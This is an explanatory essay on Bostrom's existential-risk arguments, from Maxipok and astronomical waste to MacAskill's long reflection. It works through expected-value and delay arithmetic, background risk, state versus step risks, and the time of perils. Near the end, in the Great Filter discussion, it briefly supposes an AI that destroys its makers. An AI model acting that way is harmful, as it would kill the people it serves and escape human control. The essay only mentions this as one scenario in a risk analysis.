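# Maxipok, astronomical waste and safety before speed: the arguments that came before the long reflection

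## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Between 2001 and 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made three arguments about humanity's long-term future. He proposed a rule of thumb, which he named Maxipok, that people who want to help humanity as a whole should make it as likely as possible that no catastrophe ever ends the human future or cripples it for good. He also argued that every year without advanced technology and the settlement of space is a loss, because they could one day support enormous numbers of happy people, but that a long delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk of never getting there. Finally, he argued that if nobody yet knows what a very good future would consist of, there is value in keeping options open until people know more. In the late 2010s William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed that humanity should first make itself safe and then spend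 a very long time working out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible. He called this period the long reflection.

The arguments in this report concern whether people who do not know what a good long-term future is should commit to their best guess and start building it, or survive first and decide later.

The usual reason for deciding later is that people in the past were confident in moral views that turned out to be wrong. Wiblin and Harris (2018) give the example of Immanuel Kant in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, the write-up of an interview with MacAskill. Kant was an early champion of universal democracy and international cooperation, but he also thought that women had no place in civil society, that illegitimate children deserved fewer legal protections, and that the races differed in moral worth. If some power in Kant's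 day had been able to fix the world's institutions permanently, on the advice of its best moral philosopher, it would have fixed those beliefs along with the admirable ones. MacAskill thinks it extremely likely that people today hold moral views that are just as wrong. The example is a stronger argument against irreversible choices than for a pause, though. Later generations dropped much of what Kant got wrong without pausing, and they could do so because nothing had made his errors permanent.

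### Existential risk and lock-in

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), defining it as a risk that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe happens when such a risk comes true. He reached the definition by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He called an outcome "terminal" if it either destroys its victims or cripples them irreversibly.

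| Who is at risk | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Theft of your car | Death |
| A region or group | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| All of humanity | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Most of the horrors of history fall outside the bottom right-hand cell. Bostrom's examples of disasters outside it include a world war with conventional weapons, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years. He added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. A ten-year Reich would be a terminal disaster for many of its victims, but humanity as a whole could eventually recover.

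The word "permanently" therefore matters, and it brings in a second idea, lock-in. A lock-in is a state of the world, such as a regime or a set of ruling values, that is extremely unlikely ever to end. In contrast to the ten-year Reich, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes a global regime that nobody can ever overthrow because its surveillance is so thorough and its control over its subjects' brain chemistry is so effective. People would still be alive under such a regime, perhaps in large numbers, but if it blocked all further progress it would be an existential catastrophe. A lock-in can also be good, such as a ban on slavery that no future government could repeal. People who are unsure of their values may not be able to tell a good lock-in from a bad one when they make it.

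"Risk" here has a subjective sense. Before the first test of an atomic bomb in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work, ordered a study of the possibility. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because the people who had to decide could not yet rule it out and had only their own best estimates to go on.

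### Expected value

One way to choose under that sort of uncertainty is to pick the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the interview, MacAskill gives the example of a glass of beer that is 99% likely to be delicious and 1% likely to contain a fatal poison. If the pleasure of the beer has a value of 1, the expected value of drinking it is 0.99 minus 0.01 times the badness of death, which comes to zero if death is 99 times as bad as the beer is good. Death is surely much worse than that. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the expected value is 0.99 − 100, or about −99, so the sensible person leaves the glass alone even though the beer is almost certainly fine.

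The same arithmetic explains why Bostrom gives so much attention to catastrophes that may well never happen. If the loss is large enough, a small reduction in its probability is worth more than a guaranteed benefit of ordinary size.

MacAskill points out that expected value reasoning can go wrong when probabilities are tiny or values are infinite. Suppose you think there is a one in a million chance that lying is infinitely wrong, as some absolutist moral theories might imply. One millionth of infinity is still infinity, so by this method you should not lie even to save a hundred lives. MacAskill says that this "just seems crazy". Bostrom also acknowledged in 2013 that infinite values and extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value. Neither of them gives up the method because of this, but a conclusion that depends on a tiny probability of a huge payoff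 deserves more suspicion than one that depends on, say, a 10% chance of losing everything.

### Who counts

Calculating expected value requires a theory of value, and two such theories conflict on almost every question about the far future.

According to total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing across everyone who will ever live. A world of one billion people, each with a wellbeing of 8 on some scale, has a total of 8 billion. A world of ten billion people at 5 has a total of 50 billion, so it is better on this view, although each person in it is worse off. Bostrom's 2013 calculations adopt this framework as a simplification, so they give a life of a given length and quality the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists.

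On a person-affecting view, what matters is the welfare of people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Curing a sick child is good because the child benefits. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, nobody is worse off, so on this view nothing has gone wrong. Human extinction would still be terrible because billions of people would die, but the absence of later generations would not add to the loss.

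In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) found serious faults in both. Total utilitarianism leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population that flourishes. In the example above, a thousand billion people at a wellbeing of 0.1 would rank above both of the other worlds, because their wellbeing would add up to 100 billion.

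Parfit's case against the person-affecting view rests on the fact that large policy choices affect who is born. A choice such as whether to use up a natural resource quickly changes who meets whom and when they have children. After enough time, the people alive under one policy are entirely different from those who would have lived under the other. If the policy leaves them a poorer world, it is still not worse for any of them, since without it they would not exist. Parfit was sure that there is a moral objection to such a policy, but he argued that anyone who also wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion cannot base the objection on a person-affecting principle. He called the principle that would solve all of this Theory X, and he admitted that he had not found it. The ignorance in the opening question is therefore real, since even one of the most careful writers on the subject had no theory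 of which futures are better than others.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit was nonetheless confident about one comparison, and Bostrom later quoted it at length. It has three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which step down is bigger. He thought most people would say the step from peace to the war that kills 99%. He believed the step from 99% to 100% is very much greater.

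If only the people alive at the time count, most people are right. With a population of eight billion, the first step kills 7.92 billion and the second kills the remaining 80 million, so the first is 99 times as large. Parfit's answer depends on the future that the 80 million make possible. He wrote that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were a single day, the part so far would last a fraction of a second (about 0.4 seconds, taking civilization to be five thousand years old). If the 80 million survive, humanity could still have the rest of the day, which by Bostrom's most cautious estimate is room for at least ten million billion lives.

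Parfit thought that two very different groups would share his view. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness, would agree because extinction would remove nearly all the happiness there could ever be. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about the highest achievements in the sciences, in the arts and in progress towards a just world community. They would agree because the highest achievements of all three kinds probably lie in future centuries. Parfit had particular hopes for ethics. Few people who did not believe in a god had ever made it their life's work, and many people had studied it systematically in a non-religious way only since about 1960. He called non-religious ethics the youngest and least advanced of the sciences. Extinction would thus also end the search for what is worth having when that search has barely begun.

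The comparison rests on some assumptions. The survivors must be able to rebuild, because otherwise the war that kills 99% is an existential catastrophe too, only a slower one. The long future must be good on the whole. When Bostrom classed sudden extinction as a disaster in 2002, he noted that this assumes being alive is not worse than not existing. The lost future must also matter for its own sake. Bostrom mentions the philosopher James Lenman, who argued that it makes little difference when humankind dies out, as long as it does not happen too soon. On a strict person-affecting view, too, the step from 99% to 100% is again the smaller one. I think the disagreement over whether the lost future matters for its own sake is the most important of these.

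 No further fact about war or recovery would settle it, because it concerns whether people who might never exist can be a loss.

### From a talk in Palo Alto to the long reflection

Bostrom first presented the idea of existential risk in April 2001, at a Palo Alto gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation with a special interest in nanotechnology. He then posted a "beefed-up version" of the talk, as he described it in Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper in March 2002. The paper defines existential risk, classifies the ways the future could be lost, and states Maxipok in a short passage at the end. Bostrom also complained in it that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. His estimate of the total risk was subjective. He thought it misguided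 to put the figure below 25%, and added that even 1% would deserve serious attention.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) examines what is lost when technology develops late. It concludes that utilitarians should maximize the safety of technological development rather than its speed, though a utilitarian might expect the opposite. Safety here means the probability that humanity eventually settles space at all.

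Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in *Global Policy*, Bostrom repeated Maxipok almost word for word, quoted Parfit's comparison, and added a passage on uncertainty about values. He wrote that humanity's present understanding of what is valuable "might well be confused". If so, he argued, there is great option value (the value of being able to choose later, with better knowledge) in preserving the ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it.

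MacAskill described the long reflection in the January 2018 interview and again in a podcast that September. In 2019 the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, added the idea to its research agenda, and in March 2020 Toby Ord, MacAskill's colleague at Oxford, discussed it in his book *The Precipice*. On the day the book came out, MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, gathered the statements he could find and remarked on how few public sources there were. Proposals for the length of the long reflection range from centuries to millions of years, according to *Long reflection*, an entry in the wiki of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site.

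MacAskill explains the scale with a comparison to choosing a career. A young person does well to think for a while before committing to one path, and ten thousand years of thought is brief for a civilization that may last a billion years. It is one part in a hundred thousand, or about seven hours in a life of eighty years.

### Three things a plan to wait must explain

Anyone who recommends that humanity survive first and decide later must start by saying whether the wait is acceptable. Even if the wait is equivalent to only seven hours of a lifetime, the loss depends on what goes unused in the meantime, whether each year of waiting adds a risk of catastrophe, and how much weight to give the people who will die before the wait ends. Bostrom's argument about delay covers the first of these more fully than the other two.

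Under maxipok, the priority while irreversible choices are postponed is to avoid existential catastrophe. That may be too little if a civilization can avoid every catastrophe and still drift into a future far worse than the one it could have had. It may also be too much to ask if the only way to become safe is to make some of those irreversible choices.

Delay is worthwhile only if later people will judge value better than people do now and will have the power and the will to act on what they learn. Parfit hoped for progress in ethics and called the hope "not irrational", since nobody can know how the subject will develop, but this is modest support for waiting ten thousand years.

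## What a delay costs: the astronomical waste argument

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom treats the unused energy as an opportunity cost, meaning the value of what people could have done with it. He tried to estimate how many worthwhile lives will never exist because of each second of delay in settling space.

### Counting the lives

Bostrom limits the count to the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs. It holds only a small part of the resources that humanity could reach. He left out the rest because the larger the region, the less certain it is that another civilization will not have settled parts of it first. The estimate has four steps:

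1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars (a one followed by thirteen zeros, or ten trillion).
2. With very advanced nanotechnology, a planet-sized computer could use the energy of one star to perform 10⁴² operations per second. This figure comes from the futurist Robert Bradbury. All the stars together would power 10⁵⁵ operations per second.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating its surroundings adds little. The computers could therefore run 10³⁸ human minds at once.
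4. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs about 10³⁸ lives. A century has 3.2 billion seconds, so this is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

All of these people are simulated. The count only matters if a simulated mind has the same moral importance as a living one. The EA Forum's wiki entry, also called *Astronomical Waste*, points out that this requires consciousness to depend on how a brain functions and not on what it is made of. Bostrom adds a second estimate that avoids this assumption. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them at once. Each second of delay would then prevent over 10¹³ lives, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today.

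He called this his most conservative figure, but it is based on ten billion people per star, far more than the lower bound he used in 2013. There he assumed that one star in a thousand has a habitable planet and that each such planet supports a billion people, which averages a million people per star. With that assumption, the 2003 method gives about three billion lives per second.

Ćirković, a Belgrade astronomer, reached a far larger number in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* by calculating what the laws of physics would allow, rather than what machines people might build. The stars of the supercluster give out at least as much light as a trillion suns, or about 10⁴⁸ joules in a century. Processing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is lower at lower temperatures. At the present temperature of empty space, about 2.7 degrees above absolute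 zero, a century of that light could process 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits. He supposed that a civilization could use a tenth of the energy, and took the complexity of one human being to be 10²³ bits, a figure from the physicist Freeman Dyson. This gives 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century of delay.

That is 500 million times Bostrom's figure. If one bit counts as one operation, the gap arises because Ćirković assumes computing about 160,000 times more productive than Bradbury's, and because he allows each life about 3,000 times fewer operations than the 3 × 10²⁶ that a century at 10¹⁷ operations per second takes.

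Bostrom knew of this estimate. *Practical Cosmology Symposium* (Walker 2002) had announced the two papers as the opening pair of an online symposium run by the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which Walker edited. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom cites the higher figure but sets it aside, because a lower bound should rest on cautious assumptions and no known technology comes close to using the lost resources as efficiently as that estimate requires. He preferred to count only machines whose feasibility someone had already argued for in detail.

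### From speed to safety

These numbers seem to be a reason to hurry. If research or economic growth brought the settlement of the supercluster forward by one second, it would add 10²⁹ lives by Bostrom's main count, which few charities could match.

Ćirković did conclude that humanity should hurry. He imagined a civilization that sees no reason to rush because it believes its universe will support life forever. Its astronomers then discover that the expansion of space is accelerating, which will eventually put distant resources out of reach. He argued that the civilization should then start settling other stars early, and he thought that humanity was making a similar discovery. He warned that an "overly conservative approach" to settling space could lose a substantial fraction of all the conscious experience that humanity might have had.

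His 5 × 10⁴⁶ is a number of lives, and he did not calculate what fraction of all possible lives it is. If the supercluster's resources last a billion years, a century is one ten-millionth of that time, however many lives are possible.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom changes direction when he compares delay with existential catastrophe. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can realistically affect only delays of years or decades. A delay of that length would lose a tiny part of the future, but an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. He concludes that a utilitarian's priorities "number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk, and that reducing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

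The wiki entry *Astronomical Waste*, drawing on a 2013 post by the researcher Paul Christiano, compares the losses from delay and from existential risk over a decade. Humanity loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value by leaving the universe's resources unused for that long. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe in the same decade is an expected loss of a thousandth of that value, a million times as much.

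According to the same entry, many writers now use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction. In 2012, for example, Carl Shulman wrote of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid wiped out humanity. The entry suggests calling this "astronomical stakes" instead, so that "astronomical waste" can keep its original meaning. If the resources last a billion years, a century of delay loses 10³⁸ simulated lives, while immediate extinction loses 10⁴⁵, ten million times as many. Readers who know only the newer meaning may think Bostrom was only saying that extinction would be terrible, and miss that he was giving a reason to accept the waste from delay.

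### The exchange rate between delay and risk

Bostrom does not show how he arrived at 10 million years, but a simple model gives the same answer. Suppose that the universe's resources will last another T years, and that the value of the future is proportional to the time for which humanity uses them. Let p be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if humanity goes ahead at once, and q the chance if it first waits D years. The expected value is proportional to p × T if it goes ahead and to q × (T − D) if it waits. Waiting is therefore better when

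q × (T − D) > p × T, or equivalently D < T × (q − p) / q.

A delay that is short compared with T is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by a larger proportion than it shortens the remaining time.

If T is a billion years and waiting cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, then p is 0.90, q is 0.91, and the longest worthwhile delay is a billion × 0.01 / 0.91, or about 11 million years. After that wait, 989 million years would remain, and 91% of 989 million is the same as 90% of a billion.

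In this model, cutting the risk by one percentage point always justifies a delay of at least 10 million years, because q cannot be more than 1. A cut from 1% to zero justifies exactly 10 million years, a cut from 50% to 49% nearly 20 million, and a cut from 90% to 89% about 91 million. The worse the odds, the longer the delay a one-point cut justifies, because the extra point is a larger share of a small chance of survival.

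A delay of 1,000 years would use up one millionth of a billion-year future. For a civilization with a 90% chance of survival, the delay would be worthwhile if it raised that chance by at least about 0.00009 percentage points. By Bostrom's count, the same delay would mean the loss of 10³⁹ potential simulated lives.

The number of lives per second does not appear in the formula because it multiplies both sides and cancels out. Bostrom and Ćirković could therefore disagree by a factor of 500 million about what a century is worth and still agree on how long to wait for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on T and on how much the delay reduces the risk.

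Bostrom slightly overstates the result when he writes in *Astronomical Waste* that even the slightest effect on the probability of settling space outweighs any effect on its timing. By the formula, a precaution that delays settlement by ten years has to raise the chance of survival by at least one part in a hundred million, so an increase of one part in a trillion would not justify the delay. Nobody can measure effects that small, so the rule is useful mainly for precautions that plausibly raise the chance of survival by far more than the minimum.

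The model also assumes that waiting adds no danger. Ćirković thought that a civilization faces more risk before it has spread out, and any such risk must be subtracted from the gain. He also assumed, as the model does, that settlement would follow the same path whenever it began. Bostrom was discussing delays of years or decades, not a deliberate pause of ten thousand years, though his exchange rate easily allows one.

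### How long the resources last

A billion years is a cautious reading of Bostrom's remark that galaxies last for billions. Ord (2021) offers a way to check it in *The Edges of Our Universe*, which calculates how much of the universe humanity could ever reach and how fast that amount is shrinking. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a signal sent from Earth today can never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies are within that distance. The limit moves inwards by about one light year per year, and volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the reachable region loses about three parts in 16.5 billion each year, which is roughly one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies.

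The middle column of this table is based on Ord's figures, and its first row is scaled from his yearly rate. The last column applies the exchange rate to a civilization that starts with a 90% chance of survival.

| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost | Rise in survival chance needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 0.00002 percentage points |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.02 points |
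| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.2 points |
| 100 million years | 2% | 1.8 points |
| 1 billion years | 20% | No rise is large enough |

On these figures, cutting risk from 10% to 9% justifies a delay of about 60 million years, so the billion-year assumption makes delay look five or six times as harmful as it is. But a billion-year delay would lose a fifth of the reachable galaxies, and a civilization that is already 90% likely to survive cannot gain enough safety to make up for that. Ships travelling at only 2% of the speed of light would reach far fewer galaxies, but a delay would still lose about the same share of them.

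Three galaxies a year is thousands of stars every second, an enormous loss in absolute terms. But Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, had already rejected a "grand strategy of haste" because the loss is small relative to everything humanity could still reach.

The starlight that worried Bostrom is also going to waste in galaxies that remain within reach, but Ord thinks this loss may be insignificant. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7%. If a future civilization could use such methods, the starlight it had missed would be tiny compared with its energy supply. New stars will also keep forming for between one and a hundred trillion years.

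It may even be better to use some resources late. A computer needs less energy to erase a bit of information when its surroundings are colder, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy could power a trillion times as much computation as today if nothing else limited it, though he notes that other researchers have questioned the idea. In 2013 Bostrom made a similar point and added that a civilization would need billions of years to gather even 1% of the resources it could ever reach. What it produces in its first few million years is therefore a negligible part of the total, and starting on a good path matters much more. He calls even a delay of several million years "brief".

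The main deadline, then, is for setting out, and it could be much earlier if another civilization is also expanding, though nobody knows whether there is one. Bostrom mentions in a note that hostile extraterrestrials could shorten the time humanity has to gather resources. If humanity started late, others might already have taken much of the space, and the loss from delay would depend on how fast they were moving.

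The cosmology could also be wrong. The figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. When Ord wrote, measurements agreed with this to within about 10% but did not rule out alternatives. If the density grows over time, expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and humanity might have much less time. If the acceleration stopped, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies humanity could reach, and a delay would probably waste less.

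### What the argument assumes about value

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since most people think that even present lives are usually worthwhile, and a civilization capable of settling a supercluster could probably provide the minimum conditions for a good life. But a civilization able to provide those conditions might not do so. If most of its members were miserable, delay would be good, because each second of it would prevent an enormous amount of suffering.

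Bostrom also assumes that value adds up across people, as total utilitarianism does. The argument works equally well for someone who values relationships, good character, self-expression or the appreciation of beauty as well as happiness, as long as more lives with these things are better than fewer. He relaxes the assumption further to allow for goods such as diversity, which may grow more slowly than the population, provided that some significant part of what matters still adds up.

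Relaxing the assumption that value grows in proportion to the number of happy people strengthens Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed. Suppose each extra galaxy of happy people adds a little less value than the one before. A delay that loses 1% of the galaxies then loses less than 1% of the value, because the lost galaxies would have added the least, while extinction still loses all of it.

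Bostrom assumes that a life is worth the same whenever it happens, and says that some degree of discounting would not change the conclusion that the waste is enormous. But the delay worth accepting for a given gain in safety is very sensitive to discounting. At a discount rate of 0.1% per year, with survival rising from 90% to 91% as before, the longest worthwhile delay falls from 11 million years to about 11 years. Even a rate of one part in a million per year cuts it to about 11,000 years. Utilitarians usually reject discounting, though Bostrom notes that they may have to compromise if their actions could affect infinitely many people, a possibility he sets aside.

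The calculation also counts people who may never exist. Bostrom accepts at the end of the paper that the balance between speed and safety is different on a person-affecting view.

### What the wait would have to achieve

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom accepts delays only to raise the chance that humanity settles space at all. He does not propose using a delay to work out what is valuable. Such a pause is meant to make the future better if humanity does survive, and his calculation cannot account for that benefit because it takes the worth of future lives as given.

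Ord writes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it increased the speed of spacecraft, the chance of reaching the launch date, or the quality of what the civilization accomplished in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. By this measure, ten thousand years of moral inquiry would be worthwhile if it made the outcome better by two parts in a million.

A civilization could in principle leave first and think afterwards, since most of the loss comes from setting out late. But Ord describes a difficulty: after about 150 billion years, settlements in separate groups of galaxies will no longer be able to affect one another, and long before that their values could drift apart until they no longer share their original aims. They would need to be heading in a good direction before they lost contact, which is a reason to agree on some things early, though it doesn't settle what those things should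 be.

Two parts in a million is a very low bar, so little would be lost by deliberating for a long time, but this isn't evidence that deliberation would clear the bar. A thousand years of argument might leave people with worse values than they started with. If that made the future worse by even one part in a million, it would double the loss from waiting in the billion-year model. The number of stars and the rate at which galaxies recede have no bearing on whether deliberation is more likely to improve people's values or worsen them.

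## When waiting carries its own risk

The claim that one percentage point of safety is worth 10 million years of delay assumes that nothing else can go wrong during the delay. But an asteroid or a nuclear war could end civilization in that time. Suppose each year of waiting carries the same small chance, r, of an existential catastrophe. The chance of surviving D years is then about e^(−rD). When rD is small, this is close to 1 − rD, so ten years at 0.1% a year lower the chance of survival by about one percentage point.

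The condition for a worthwhile wait gains one factor. Waiting is now better than going ahead at once when

e^(−rD) × q × (T − D) > p × T.

As before, p and q are the chances of avoiding catastrophe without and with the precautions, and T is how long the universe's resources will last. If T is a billion years and the wait lasts a few thousand, T − D is practically the same as T, and both drop out. What remains is

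D < ln(q / p) / r,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Bostrom mentions one official figure for r, the annual background risk, in a note to his 2013 paper. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, which compounds to 9.5% over a century. At that rate, cutting the risk of going ahead from 10% to 9% justifies a wait of 0.011 / 0.001, or about 11 years. Without background risk, the same cut justified a wait of 11 million years.

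A discount rate of 0.1% a year also gave 11 years, because the arithmetic is identical. Stern's team used their extinction figure to help set a discount rate. But a utilitarian who refuses to value people less merely because they live later still has to count the chance that they will never live.

The cost of waiting depends heavily on r:

| Risk per year | Risk per century | Expected value lost by waiting 1,000 years | Lost by waiting 10,000 years | Longest wait justified by a cut from 10% to 9% |
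|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% | 11 years |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 110 years |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 1,100 years |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 11,000 years |

To keep the expected loss from a thousand-year wait under 1%, the annual risk of existential catastrophe, r, has to be below about 1 in 100,000. For a ten-thousand-year wait, it has to be below about 1 in a million. The starlight that goes unused during either wait is a small loss in comparison.

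Background risk also means that deliberation must improve the future by more to justify the delay. Without that risk, ten thousand years of moral inquiry would have to improve the future by only two parts in a million. At Stern's rate, humanity would have a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving that long, so the inquiry would have to make the future 22,000 times as valuable. At a risk of 1 in a million a year, it would have to make the future about 1% better. A long deliberation therefore sacrifices little expected value only after people have made the background risk very low.

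### How high the risk is now

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had studied the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10–20%. An informal poll of mainly academic experts gave a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100, though he warned that the respondents might not represent the wider field. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) lists a similar estimate of 1 in 6, and one of 1 in 2 for the collapse of civilization. It also lists nearly 1 in 5 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but this is probably the 19% from that poll and not new evidence.

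A risk of 1 in 6 spread evenly over a hundred years is about 0.18% a year, almost twice Stern's rate. All of these numbers are largely guesses, and they cover every source of danger. Bostrom thinks the great majority of the danger comes from human activity, particularly technologies that nobody has built yet.

Natural risks alone are much smaller. Humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. If nature had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping people out each year, the odds of lasting 200,000 years would be about 2 in a billion. At 1 in 100,000 they would be 14%, and at 1 in a million 82%. Humanity's survival makes the first rate very hard to believe, but it is weak evidence for choosing between the other two. Bostrom adds that this record is somewhat less reassuring than it looks, because nobody could observe a history that had ended in extinction.

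A thousand-year wait would carry little risk only once the total risk fell to roughly the level that humanity's survival so far suggests for natural causes alone. That would require eliminating nearly all man-made risk first.

### State risks and step risks

For a pause in building new technology, r should not include the danger of building that technology. Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machines far more intelligent than people. A state risk comes with being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it, while a step risk comes with moving from one condition to another.

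The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids to explain state risk, which grows the longer we stay in a dangerous state. If nobody deflects them, the chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one does by 2029. This is a reason to leave the dangerous state quickly. A step risk comes from a transition, and its total doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes, so there is no general presumption for hurrying or delaying it. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

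It also infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural risks are mostly state risks, human-made risks are mostly step risks, and human-made risks are much larger. But some human-made risks are state risks. The first bomb test was a step risk, but the danger from the nuclear arsenals that followed accumulates every year that they exist. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that large arsenals on hair-trigger alert inevitably carry a significant risk of accidental war. That risk would remain if governments stopped all dangerous research, because they would still have the warheads.

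Delay can make a transition safer if people use the time well. Suppose a transition would carry a 10% risk today, research halves that risk at regular intervals, and waiting adds a state risk of 0.1% a year, which is Stern's figure. The best time to go ahead is when another year of research would remove less risk than the wait would add.

| Time research takes to halve the step risk | Best wait | Chance of surviving both the wait and the step |
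|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 years | 99% |
| 10 years | 28 years | 96% |
| 30 years | 38 years | 92% |
| 100 years | none | 90% |

The longest waits come at intermediate research speeds, because fast research makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow research makes it pointless. Bostrom found the same pattern in later calculations of life expectancy, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*. If the state risk were lower, at 1 in 100,000 a year, a wait of about 610 years would be justified even at the slowest research speed in the table.

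It therefore matters how large today's state risks are compared with the risk of the step to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on part of Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the state risks to be small. The notes also include an objection from Kenzi Amodei, who starts from the fact that astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilization that has spread among them. At least one step between the birth of a star and such a civilization must therefore be extremely hard, and this step is called the Great Filter. If the filter is still ahead of humanity, humanity will probably fail at it. A runaway AI that spread through space would be as visible as a civilization that did, so it is a poor candidate for the filter. A danger that arrives before AI would be a better candidate, and the state risks would then be higher than Bostrom assumed.

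The argument has force only if the hard step lies ahead of us, and the notes acknowledge that it could instead be the origin of life. One commenter replied that the known dangers combined do not look deadly enough to stop almost every civilization, which suggests that the filter is behind us. Another pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and then not spread into space. The lack of visible alien civilizations may be a reason to raise one's estimate of r, but it doesn't determine a value for r.

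### Whether the danger will pass

The table of waiting costs holds r constant for thousands of years. Few people who worry about existential risk expect it to stay constant. They tend to think that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, and that if it survives, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. This is called the time of perils hypothesis.

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) extends a model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the simplest version, every century that humanity survives has the same value, and every century carries the same risk, R. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − R, of surviving two is (1 − R)², and so on. Summed over all centuries, the expected value of the future is (1 − R) / R times the value of one century.

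If the risk per century, R, is 20%, the future is worth 4 centuries. Removing this century's risk while leaving all later risks in place raises that to 5. If R is 1%, the future is worth 99 centuries, and removing this century's risk raises it to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so it does not depend on how dangerous the world is. In Bostrom's picture, by contrast, surviving the present secures millions of centuries.

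Under some natural changes to the model, a higher estimate of risk weakens the case for reducing it. If later centuries are more valuable than this one, for example because people will be richer or more numerous, a high risk lowers the chance that anyone will reach them. On Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Thorstad concluded that only the time of perils hypothesis can reconcile a high estimate of risk with the astronomical value of reducing it.

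The figures below apply his basic model to different assumptions about the perils. The risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| What happens to the risk | Expected length of the future, in centuries | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 20% | 4 | 1 |
| It falls to 1% after this century | 80 | 20 |
| It falls to 0.01% after this century | 8,000 | 2,000 |
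| It falls to 0.01% after 20 centuries | 119 | 30 |

Existential risk has to fall both far and soon. If the dangerous period lasts two thousand years, humanity has only a 1.2% chance of reaching the safe period that follows.

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, even if nobody ever leaves the Earth. A related criticism appears in a *Summary* of Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, which says the first mistake in the leading models concerns cumulative risk. Bostrom's reduction has to apply to the total risk over the whole billion years humanity might spend on Earth. For humanity to have even a millionth of a percentage point's chance of lasting that long, the average risk must be under about 2 in a million per century, roughly 90,000 times lower than the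 1 in 6 that some people estimate for this century. Cutting the risk in only the next hundred years achieves much less than cutting the total risk by the same amount.

Bostrom gave reasons to expect danger to fall once civilization reaches technological maturity (capabilities close to the feasible maximum). No disaster on one planet could kill everyone if there were many self-sustaining colonies in space. Fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and superintelligence would help people foresee threats. He thought the remaining danger might come mainly from hostile outsiders such as extraterrestrials.

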